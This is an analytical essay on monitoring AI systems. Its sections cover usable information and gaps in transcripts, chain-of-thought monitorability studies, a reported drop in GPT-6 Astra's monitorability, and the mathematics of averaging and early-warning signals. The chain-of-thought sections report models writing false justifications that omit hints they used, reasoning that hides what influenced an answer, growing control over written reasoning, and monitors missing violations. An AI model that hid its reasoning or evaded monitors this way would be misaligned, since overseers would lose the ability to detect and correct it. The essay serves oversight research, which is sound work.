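Even someone with access to the weights may find it hard to extract information about the internal state from a transcript. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of an enemy's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with his plans but don't help someone who can't break the code.

Their solution is to measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the observer can actually run. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average value of −log₂ p that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, where p is the probability it gave to the true answer. Let H_V(Y) be the same quantity without X. The usable information is

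I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a restricted V, the two can be very different.

Suppose a transcript records whether the customer says the parcel arrived (x₁ = 1 if so, 0 if not) and whether the courier says it did (x₂, coded the same way). All four combinations are equally likely, and the monitor has to catch cases in which the two disagree. Together, x₁ and x₂ determine whether there is a disagreement, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it. But suppose V contains only monitors that give points for each fact, add them up and turn the total into a probability. Either fact alone leaves the chance of a disagreement at 50%, and no way of awarding points does better than answering 50% every time, so the usable information is zero.

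Suppose one of the assistant's activations is a = x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both x₁ and x₂ indicate that the parcel arrived. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2a is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so a monitor that also reads a can get arbitrarily close to certainty. The activation adds no Shannon information, since anyone can compute it from x₁ and x₂, but it adds one bit of usable information for this monitor.

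Processing data can make the information in it easier to use. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't create information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) covers the usable information in one variable beyond what another provides, which is the quantity that matters when an operator already has a text monitor. Activations can provide a lot of usable information beyond the transcript even though I(A; Y | T) is zero, which is how a probe that takes little compute can match a much larger text monitor.

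More input can also mislead a monitor in a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives a version of the measure for single cases, which can be negative. If a monitor gives the true answer a probability of 50% without the input and 20% with it, the input is worth log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −1.3 bits. More information never makes an ideal observer worse on average, but it can make a real monitor worse if the monitor hasn't been trained to use it.

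### Where the record has gaps

The sufficiency argument applies only to operators who have the complete token record, and many don't. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), customers using OpenAI's reasoning models see only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic offers the full text, a summary or neither, while Google's cloud service shows the full reasoning in its console but returns only a signed code to software. A company that rents a model may therefore be monitoring a coarse-grained version of the transcript, although the developer still has the original.

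Logs can also lose material through truncation. If the assistant reads 20,000 tokens but the log keeps only the last 5,000, an instruction near the start can shape a reply that looks inexplicable in the log. An assistant may also have a memory that isn't text, such as stored lists of numbers from earlier conversations. Two conversations with identical transcripts can then have different activations, so the transcript alone doesn't determine the internal state.

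When a model carries its reasoning from one step to the next as activations instead of tokens, real monitors no longer get intermediate results in a readable form. If these hidden steps involve no randomness, an ideal observer with the weights can still compute them from the original text. If they include random choices that nobody records, the transcript is not enough for even the ideal observer to reconstruct them.

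Designers are already moving some way towards models that do more computation before writing anything. Looped transformers do this by passing each token through the same layers several times. After reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design, several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares a small looped model at depths of four, six and eight loops. On some tasks, monitors that saw only the final answer did worse as the depth increased. In several examples, the answer had become shorter and no longer included an explanation of its link to a planted cue, although the written reasoning still did.

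An unusual design doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma, which refines whole blocks of text at once, was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model. This may partly be because the test answers spanned many blocks, which the model still wrote in order.

### Written reasoning as a summary

Most current reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act or answer. This text is a summary with far less detail than the model's activations, but it can contain plans and motives that the model's actions don't show.

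*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a transformer should need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. Within a transformer, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a high layer back to a low one only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. If a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a chain of 200 steps, each of which needs the previous result, would take four passes, so the model would have to write down at least three intermediate results.

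Korbak and colleagues distinguish between *necessity*, where a model can't complete a task without writing out its reasoning, and *propensity*, the tendency of models to write out reasoning even when they could manage without it. Necessity offers the stronger assurance that the reasoning will appear in the output, because propensity depends on habits from training, which further training can change.

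A model's written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a reader will find the harmful part. The model has to write something on a long task, but the text could contain only the innocent steps, or use words in a way that people can't decode. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly write readable reasoning because they learned from human language. They also leave open whether the worst harms need long reasoning. For example, an assistant with authority to delete a database can do so without a plan.

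Several changes could make a model's written reasoning unreliable as evidence of its internal state. Developers might train so heavily on correct answers alone that the reasoning drifts away from ordinary English. They might also reward reasoning for looking good. Rewarding final answers for looking good could have a similar effect, since the same weights produce both. New designs might reason mostly in activations instead of text.

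*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides the quality of a model's written reasoning into legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer. A clear explanation can have poor coverage, and most of the debate about whether to trust written reasoning concerns that case.

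### Whether models mention their hints

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two reasoning models test questions with hints to an answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints.

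A monitor that searches for an admission would miss most of these cases. However, the experiment has to establish that the model used the clue, which is hard to do. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examined an earlier version of Anthropic's test, which used multiple-choice questions. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 of these questions without any clue. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time, or about 31%. A model that reaches the hinted answer by luck hasn't used the clue and so has nothing to admit, and counting these cases makes its reasoning look less honest than it is. Anthropic's later work corrected for guesses spread evenly over all the options, but METR points out that a model may rule out one or two before guessing.

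*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out the hint doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning unfaithful, because the model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. According to Exame's account of this work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness.

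There is also evidence of unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it on ordinary questions, for instance by checking whether a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others in this study, but not entirely faithful.

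### Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative

METR mainly argues that a monitor needs enough evidence in the text to work out what the model did, not an honest account of every step. Anthropic's clues were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything, but a monitor also has to deal with harder behaviour.

METR built 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation or a small puzzle. To rule out lucky guesses, METR used difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those the model had failed in all ten attempts. It also measured how often the model could solve each clue without written reasoning. It tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

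In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its reasoning steps nor mentioned the clue, and those may have been labelling errors. This fits the necessity argument well. But when the clues were easy, the models often didn't mention them, as Anthropic had found.

The researchers then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the mathematics problem, the written reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It had to decide whether the first model had solved the problem or used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the answers that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of the others. The detection rate was still about 99% for clues that needed no written reasoning. Skilled prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the detector fail, without success.

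Anthropic measured whether a model mentions a clue it used, while METR measured whether the model's reasoning lets a monitor detect that use. A model that never mentions a clue can still reveal that it used one, for instance by reaching a correct answer that its working doesn't support. Detection is the better measure for monitoring, but it is less useful for explaining why a model chose an answer.

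METR's figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy. The clue users and the honest solvers worked from different prompts, and the clue users' strong instructions to use the clue may have left traces in their writing. In deployment, both kinds of case would come from the same stream of conversations. A false-alarm rate of 3.8% would also give the shop about 3,800 false alarms a day from its 100,000 conversations. METR warns that its error rates may not be good enough for every use, and that simple behaviour, such as flattering a user, may leave no sign in the reasoning.

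### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released most of the test data and the code for the main score.

Researchers test monitors in three ways. In the first, they change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, they give the model a task with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the third, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that researchers can check directly, such as whether code passes its tests without solving the task.

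The score, called g-mean², is the detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of positives and clears 80% of negatives scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The score gives both errors equal weight, so, like AUROC, it can't be used to judge whether the false alarms would be tolerable when harm is rare.

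OpenAI found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and that monitors with access to the reasoning do substantially better than those limited to actions. The benefit depends on the hazard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough by themselves. But if a model does badly on a safety test, its actions can be the same whether it failed on purpose or lacked the ability, so a monitor needs other evidence, such as the reasoning, to tell the two cases apart.

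A British test produced the opposite result. According to Exame, the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published the number of cases or an explanation. Plausible reasoning may have led the monitor to dismiss actions it would otherwise have flagged. The institute also warns that models from one family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily required it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

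An ideal observer could never do worse with the reasoning added, so the monitor missed these violations because it didn't use the text properly. A practical safeguard would be to run one monitor on actions alone and another on the full record, and to investigate when either raises an alarm. Together they would miss at most 19% of violations in this test, but they would raise more false alarms.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

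On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there.

OpenAI tested three monitors. One saw the inputs and the reasoning, one saw the inputs, actions and outputs, and the third saw everything. The results for Astra compared with Sol were mixed:

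| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows when it is long |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the fall in the first row occurs because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing, so the monitor has less to read. In several tests the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long pieces of reasoning of similar length, but in others it remained. For example, when a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answer to a health question, the reasoning often gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion.

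Only part of the improvement in the second row is reassuring. In some tests, Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often, which is a real gain. In another test, both models broke the rules and Astra was worse at hiding it. Two more differences came largely from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

The fall matters more because Astra also needs written reasoning less. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could do many more tasks than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. This undermines necessity, the stronger of the two grounds for trusting the text. METR's near-perfect results applied to tasks that the models it tested couldn't do without writing, and Astra needs writing for fewer tasks.

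Propensity has weakened as well. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over their reasoning as a safety advantage. Researchers measure this control by giving a model a question and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can't follow a harmless style rule is unlikely to be able to hide a plan, although the two tasks aren't the same.

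OpenAI hasn't established what caused the change in Astra's control, which increased during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful results. The company is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward the reasoning text directly, and quite confident that the model's architecture didn't cause the change. It found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. It stresses that its most worrying findings come from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra respects security limits better than Sol.

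Some of the evidence for that last claim also depends on monitoring. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. If the monitor catches a smaller share of Astra's violations than of Sol's, the true difference is smaller than the difference between these counts. If it caught 90% of Sol's, for example, it would have to have caught only 42% of Astra's for both to have committed the same number. That would be a very large drop, so Astra is probably better behaved on these tasks, though by less than the raw counts show.

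Later results are consistent with the September announcement. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at avoiding detection through its reasoning, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked the trend to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better can do more without writing their reasoning down, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

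A model's need to write out its reasoning may also protect monitoring less than Korbak and colleagues hoped. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that researchers should replace the split between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with several levels, and test each level separately for each property a monitor has to predict. For example, a model might need to write out a calculation without needing to write down what the result is for.

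Developers may be able to restore some of the lost information through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning has high mutual information with its own output. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them because of training against a monitor, the method improved monitoring in all three. However, it targets information about the output, and a deliberately poor answer can follow predictably from a false explanation. Its value for catching hidden motives will depend on whether the reasoning also becomes more informative about those motives.

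## Averaging out fast dynamics

Averages such as a loss curve or a daily flag rate are meant to leave out rapid changes. Mathematicians have studied when this is safe in slow-fast systems, whose parts change at very different speeds, with climate and weather as a common example. Researchers treat neural network training in a similar way. Kifer (2007) notes in *Large Deviations and Adiabatic Transitions for Dynamical Systems and Markov Processes* that astronomers were already averaging out fast motions in the 19th century, without a rigorous justification.

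### Deriving the averaged equation

Let X be the slow variable and Y the fast one:

dX/dt = f(X, Y)

dY = (1/ε) g(X, Y) dt + (1/√ε) s(X, Y) dW

dW stands for random kicks, and the small number ε sets how much faster Y changes than X. With ε = 0.01, Y changes as much in 0.01 units of time as X does in one unit. X and Y together are the internal state, and X alone is the summary.

The aim is an equation for X that doesn't mention Y. Röckner and Xie (2020), in *Averaging Principle and Normal Deviations for Multiscale Stochastic Systems*, give the intuition: X barely moves while Y settles down, and by the time X has moved noticeably, Y has almost settled again. The derivation follows from this:

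1. Hold X fixed at some value x and let Y run. In the long run, Y spends a definite share of its time in each range of values. Call this distribution μ_x.
2. Choose a time step Δ that is short for X but long for Y, such as Δ = 0.01 when ε = 0.0001. During the step, X changes by the integral of f(X, Y) over time, which is close to the integral of f(x, Y) because X has hardly moved.
3. Y goes through 100 of its own time units in that step, so the average of f over the step is close to its average over μ_x. X therefore changes by about Δ × F(x), where F(x) = ∫ f(x, y) μ_x(dy).
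4. Repeat from the new value of X. As ε and then Δ shrink, the steps join up into the averaged equation, dX/dt = F(X).

Bouchet, Grafke and colleagues (2015), in *Large Deviations in Fast-Slow Systems*, reach the same result through expected values. Let u(t, x, y) be the expected value of some function of X at time t, if the system starts at x and y. It obeys

∂u/∂t = f ∂u/∂x + (1/ε) Lu,

where L describes the effect of Y's own motion. Write u as u₀ + εu₁ plus smaller terms. The terms of size 1/ε balance only if Lu₀ = 0, so u₀ can't depend on y. The next terms give ∂u₀/∂t = f ∂u₀/∂x + Lu₁. Averaging over μ_x removes Lu₁, because Y's motion no longer changes any average once Y has settled, and it turns f into F. This leaves ∂u₀/∂t = F ∂u₀/∂x, which describes a system that follows the averaged equation.

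Since u₀ doesn't depend on y, knowing where Y started hardly improves a forecast of X, so X is a nearly closed summary.

The argument works only if Y settles into a single long-run distribution for each fixed x, and does so quickly compared with X. Röckner and Xie guarantee this distribution by assuming that random kicks act on Y in every direction and that a pull back towards the centre dominates when Y is far away.

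The theorem also needs a fixed time horizon. For any chosen time T, the largest gap between X and the averaged path up to T shrinks to zero as ε does. But an operator's system has a fixed ε, and T grows for as long as the system runs.

### Small and large departures from the average

Up to a fixed time, the gap between X and the averaged path is typically of order √ε, and Röckner and Xie note that this rate can't be improved in general. Making the fast variable 100 times faster therefore reduces the gap only tenfold. The gap divided by √ε follows a Gaussian process whose size depends on how strongly Y affects X and how long Y's fluctuations last. An operator who knows these quantities can draw a band around the averaged path and investigate when X leaves it.

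Much larger departures from the average also happen, and the theory of large deviations covers them. In a simplified version of an example from Kraaij and Schlottke's *A large deviation principle for Markovian slow-fast systems* (2020), the fast variable switches between two states at rate n = 1/ε, and X moves at one speed in state 1 and another in state 2. On average, X moves at the midpoint of the two speeds. For X to move at the first speed throughout a period T, the fast variable must stay in state 1, which has probability e^(−nT) if it starts there. With n = 20 and T = 1, that is about two in a billion. The probability of spending three quarters of the time in state 1 falls more slowly, roughly as e^(−0.13nT).

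The probability of a large departure within a fixed time is generally exponentially small in 1/ε. But over times exponentially long in 1/ε, such departures become likely and can carry the system from one stable state to another.

### A system with two stable states

Kelly and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) study a simple case in *Fluctuations in the heterogeneous multiscale methods for fast-slow systems*. With all its constants set to 1, it reads

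dX/dt = Y − X³

dY = (1/ε)(X − Y) dt + (1/√ε) dW.

When X is fixed at x, Y fluctuates around x with a variance of 1/2. Replacing Y by its average gives F(x) = x − x³, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. The points 1 and −1 are stable, because the averaged motion leads back to them from either side, while 0 is unstable. Suppose X = 1 is normal operation and X = −1 is harmful. Under the averaged equation, a system that starts near 1 stays there forever.

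The real X fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about √ε/2. Occasionally, many small pushes in the same direction carry it past 0, and it then usually falls to −1. Since Y affects X linearly here, a formula from Bouchet and colleagues gives the rate exactly to leading order, and the expected wait grows like e^(1/(2ε)).

| ε | Typical fluctuation of X | e^(1/(2ε)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 150 |
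| 0.05 | 0.11 | 22,000 |
| 0.025 | 0.08 | 490 million |

The actual wait for a jump also includes a factor that isn't given by large-deviation theory. All three systems have the same averaged equation, so nobody can tell from that equation whether a jump is likely this week or practically impossible.

Kelly and Vanden-Eijnden ran into this problem with a method for speeding up simulations. The method simulates a short burst of the fast variable and reuses it, which is equivalent to slowing Y down by a factor λ. It gets the averaged path right but divides the exponent in the waiting time by λ, so even λ = 2 made jumps far more frequent in their simulations. Running λ independent copies of Y in parallel and averaging their effects fixed the error. A developer who tests a system in a simplified simulator could make the same mistake, getting every average right but the risk of a jump wrong by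 orders of magnitude.

Measuring the ordinary fluctuations doesn't solve the problem either. With ε = 0.05, a bell curve fitted to X's movements around 1 and extended to 0 implies that X is about 10¹⁷ times less likely to be near 0 than near 1. The correct factor is only about 22,000, because the pull back towards 1 weakens as X approaches 0.

Adding Gaussian noise to the averaged equation, with a strength that varies with X, works in this example but not in general. Bouchet and colleagues give another two-state system, in which X responds to Y² instead of Y. The Gaussian version gives almost twice the correct barrier, the number divided by ε in the exponent of the waiting time. For leaving the lower stable state with ε = 0.05, the correct exponential factor is about 9,000, while the Gaussian version gives about 8 million. The other state has almost no barrier, so X soon leaves it, even though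 both states are stable in the averaged equation.

In the first example, the real X is a much better guide than its averaged equation. The most likely climb from 0.8 to 0.2 takes nearly two units of time, which could be enough to step in. Also seeing Y would add little, since its current value stops mattering after a time of about ε. The summary can therefore replace the full internal state here, as long as the operator watches X itself. False alarms are still a problem, because with ε = 0.05 only about one in 240 excursions that reach 0.5 goes on to reach 0.

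### When the hazard is in the fast variable

The averaged equation can also be accurate for X but useless for safety, because the harm happens in Y. Suppose Y measures how far the shop assistant's decisions depart from refund policy at each moment, and the shop loses a lot of money whenever Y exceeds 4. Let Y be a Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance 1, where the correlation between its values at two moments is e^(−s) and s is the time between them, measured in correlation times.

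The average of Y over a long period T has a variance of about 2/T. Over 10,000 correlation times this is 0.0002, so the average has a standard deviation of about 0.014. If the shop also reads Y once every ten correlation times, the readings are practically independent. Each reading exceeds 4 with a probability of about 0.003%, so a million readings contain about 32 excursions above 4, and Y makes further excursions between readings.

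A million readings cover 1,000 averaging periods, and hardly any of the 1,000 averages would be more than 0.05 from zero. An excursion to 4 that lasted a full correlation time would raise the average for its period by only 0.0004, so none of the 32 excursions would be noticeable on a chart of the averages.

The hazard can also grow without moving the average. If the standard deviation of Y rises from 1 to 1.25 while its mean stays at zero, readings above 4 become about 22 times as common, at roughly 690 per million. If X depends linearly on Y, the averaged equation for X doesn't change.

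Averaging also takes time. If the correlation time is one second, the shop waits almost three hours for each average, and the refunds may have gone out by then. A count of readings above 4 is as compact as the mean and shows this hazard directly, but the shop has to know in advance which values are harmful and take readings often enough to catch them. If the excursions come from rare inputs instead of constant noise, testing may not produce any.

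### Other ways averaging fails

The fast variable may have several long-run distributions. Suppose dX/dt = Y, and Y settles at either 1 or −1 depending on where it starts, so that X steadily rises or falls. If an operator charts the average of X over many copies of the system, half rising and half falling, the chart stays flat even though X is changing in every copy. Kifer describes worse cases, in which the averaged equation has many solutions or none, or in which the real path fails to follow the averaged one from any starting point in a large region. One cause is resonance, where fast motions fall into step with each other. But Kifer also proves that averaging works for a class of strongly chaotic fast motions, except for a share of starting points that is exponentially small in 1/ε.

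The difference in speed between X and Y may also be too small for Gaussian noise to reproduce how they influence each other, as Wouters and Gottwald (2017) explain in *Edgeworth expansions for slow-fast systems with finite time scale separation*. They derive corrections from how Y's values at several different times are related. These improve the forecast for typical values of X, but the corrected probabilities can be negative, so they are a poor basis for estimating rare harm.

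Y may be stable at first and lose its stability as X drifts. Take

dX/dt = 1, dY/dt = (1/ε)(XY − Y³),

and start with X at −1 and Y at 0.1. While X is negative, Y shrinks towards 0. Once X is positive, 0 is unstable, and Y should move away to √X or −√X. But Y has become tiny by then. With ε = 0.05 it has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000, and it needs as long to grow back as it took to shrink. Y therefore returns to 0.1 only when X is close to 1, and then it quickly jumps to about 1. Throughout this delay, the system looks calm although it is already unstable. Random kicks shorten the delay by keeping Y away from zero. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* (2018) reports a delay of this type in a laboratory combustor with turbulence.

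Finally, F may be zero, so that the averaged equation predicts no change. Suppose dX/dt = Y, where Y has mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation time of ε. The mean of X stays constant, but its variance grows as 2εt. With ε = 0.01, X has typically moved by 0.14 after one unit of time and by 1 after 50. Wouters and Gottwald describe the long-run result as diffusion. If Y's effect also depends on X, the fluctuations can add a steady drift that the averaged equation leaves out.

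### Critical slowing down

Fast fluctuations can also provide a warning. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) models sudden changes as slow-fast systems in which a slowly drifting condition removes the stable state of a fast variable. A standard example is

dx/dt = p − x²,

plus some noise, where p slowly falls towards zero. While p is positive, x has a stable state at √p and an unstable one at −√p. The two meet and vanish at p = 0, and x then runs away. This is a fold bifurcation.

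A small displacement from the stable state changes at a rate of λ = −2√p times its size, so recovery slows as p falls, which is called critical slowing down. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the variance of the fluctuations as −σ²/(2λ), where σ is the strength of the noise, and the correlation between values a time τ apart as e^(λτ).

| p | Recovery time, 1/\|λ\| | Variance (in units of σ²) | Correlation one time unit apart |
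|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 25 | 0.98 |

These figures assume very weak noise. Stronger noise would push x over the edge before p reached the last rows.

The method is attractive because it needs only a record of x, not a model of the system. As *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) explains, the response to noise reveals how stable the underlying state is. Real data provide some support. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) cites a finding that autocorrelation, the correlation of a record with its own recent past, rose before eight well-known climate transitions. But this finding covers only transitions that happened, so it doesn't show how often autocorrelation rises without one.

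The sign can also be hard to detect. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* found a clear upward trend in autocorrelation when averaging over 10,000 simulated paths, but the estimate fluctuated rapidly on a single path, which is usually all an operator has. If x is recorded for 100 time units, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 10% at p = 1 and 32% at p = 0.01. The error grows near the transition because slower fluctuations provide fewer independent readings.

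### Transitions without a warning

Critical slowing down relies on assumptions that may not hold. According to *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026), the system must be resting at a fixed point, the slowing must appear in the measured quantity, and the transition must come from a loss of stability. The second assumption raises the observability problem again. For example, a speed sensor on a cart can't detect anything that affects only the cart's position.

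The same work notes that some warnings lead to no transition, and that changes in the noise can look like critical slowing down. For example, if the noise becomes 41% stronger, the variance doubles even though the system recovers as fast as before. *Early warning signals* (2013) describes critical slowing down as only one possible early-warning signal, and says that detecting some sudden shifts will probably require others.

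A transition can also happen because conditions change too quickly. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) calls this rate-induced tipping: the stable state moves, and the system can't keep up. Consider

dx/dt = (x + vt)² − 1,

whose stable state moves at speed v. If the motion stopped at any moment, x would have a stable state with the same recovery rate of 2. But when v exceeds 1, x falls behind and runs away. Checking the system's stability under fixed conditions would never reveal this danger.

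Researchers disagree on whether the usual signs come early enough in such cases. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) cites a result in which variance and autocorrelation rose before the system came closest to the critical rate. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) found that both rose only some time after the stable state was moving fastest. An operator who needs time to respond therefore can't count on these signs.

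Variance and autocorrelation can even fall as a shift becomes more likely. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes this happening when the surroundings of a stable state become narrower and steeper. The two-state system shows the same effect if its averaged motion is replaced by F(x) = c(a²x − x³), which has stable states at a and −a, and the noise stays the same. Changing a from 1 to 0.5 and c from 1 to 8 doubles the speed of recovery and halves the variance, so an alarm that responds to rising variance would indicate that the system had become safer. But the change also halves the barrier, so with ε = 0.05 the exponential factor in the waiting time falls from 22,000 to 150.

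Noise alone can also cause a jump, with no change in conditions beforehand. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* notes a debate about whether the usual warning signs are useful in this case, since the system isn't approaching a bifurcation. In the original two-state example, the variance and autocorrelation around X = 1 have no trend before the jump begins, so an operator can't use them to predict when it will come. The barrier and ε still determine how likely a jump is in any given week, but estimating them requires a model of the system or many observed jumps.

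## Watching training through averaged curves

During training, a network's weights can jump back and forth at every step while their average moves slowly. That makes training a slow-fast system, and researchers have tested whether they can average out the fast part in real networks.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent is the simplest way to train a network. If L(w) is the loss when the weights are w, the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights the opposite way:

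w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇L(w_t).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. How large a step is safe depends on the sharpness S(w), which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives.)

Suppose there is one weight x and the loss is ½Sx². The gradient is Sx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01 and a start at x = 1:

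| Sharpness | Each step multiplies x by | Size of x after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 117 |

Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. Traditional theory therefore assumes that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training.

Real networks break this assumption. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained a vision transformer to classify images from part of a standard set of small photographs, using η = 0.01 and computing each gradient from all the training examples. The sharpness climbed to 200 by about step 2,900. The weights then began to swing along the most curved direction, further each time, until the training loss rose. The sharpness then suddenly fell below 200 and the swings shrank, so training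 didn't diverge, and the sharpness began to climb again. For the rest of the run it hovered around 200, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones.

Researchers call this regime the edge of stability and have found it in many kinds of network. They understand why the sharpness stops climbing, but still can't explain why it climbs in the first place.

### Deriving the central flow

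Let w̄ be the average position of the weights and u the direction in which they swing, so that the current weights are w̄ + xu and x alternates between positive and negative. The gradient at the current weights is then approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The first term is the gradient at the average position. The second term produces the swings and changes sign with x. The third contains ∇S, the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. Since x² is positive on both sides of the swing, this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness at every step, and pushes harder as the swings grow.

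Now average over many swings. The average of x is zero, so the second term disappears. The average of x² is not zero. Calling it σ² gives

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where w now stands for the average position and one unit of time is one training step.

To find σ², Cohen and colleagues use the fact that the sharpness stays near 2/η once it gets there. Under this equation, the sharpness changes at a rate of

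dS/dt = −η[∇S·∇L + ½σ²|∇S|²].

Setting the rate to zero gives

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/|∇S|².

This is positive whenever decreasing the loss along its gradient would raise the sharpness. The resulting equation is the central flow for one unstable direction. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow, dw/dt = −η∇L(w), the usual smooth approximation to gradient descent.

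A loss with two weights shows how this works:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.01y.

The loss has a valley along x = 0, and its sharpness there is y. With η = 0.3, the threshold is about 6.67. While x is zero, y rises by 0.003 per step, and under gradient flow it would rise forever. When x is not zero, each step changes y by −0.3(½x² − 0.01). So y can stay near the threshold only if x² averages 0.02, which is also the value given by the formula for σ². The weights swing by about 0.14 to either side, which is enough to stop the sharpness from rising.

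Several directions can reach the threshold together. In the vision transformer, a second direction reached it at about step 3,600. The central flow then requires a covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the weights swing in each direction and how the swings are related. Three conditions determine Σ: no curvature may rise above 2/η, the weights swing only in directions that have reached 2/η, and no variance is negative.

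### How well the average works

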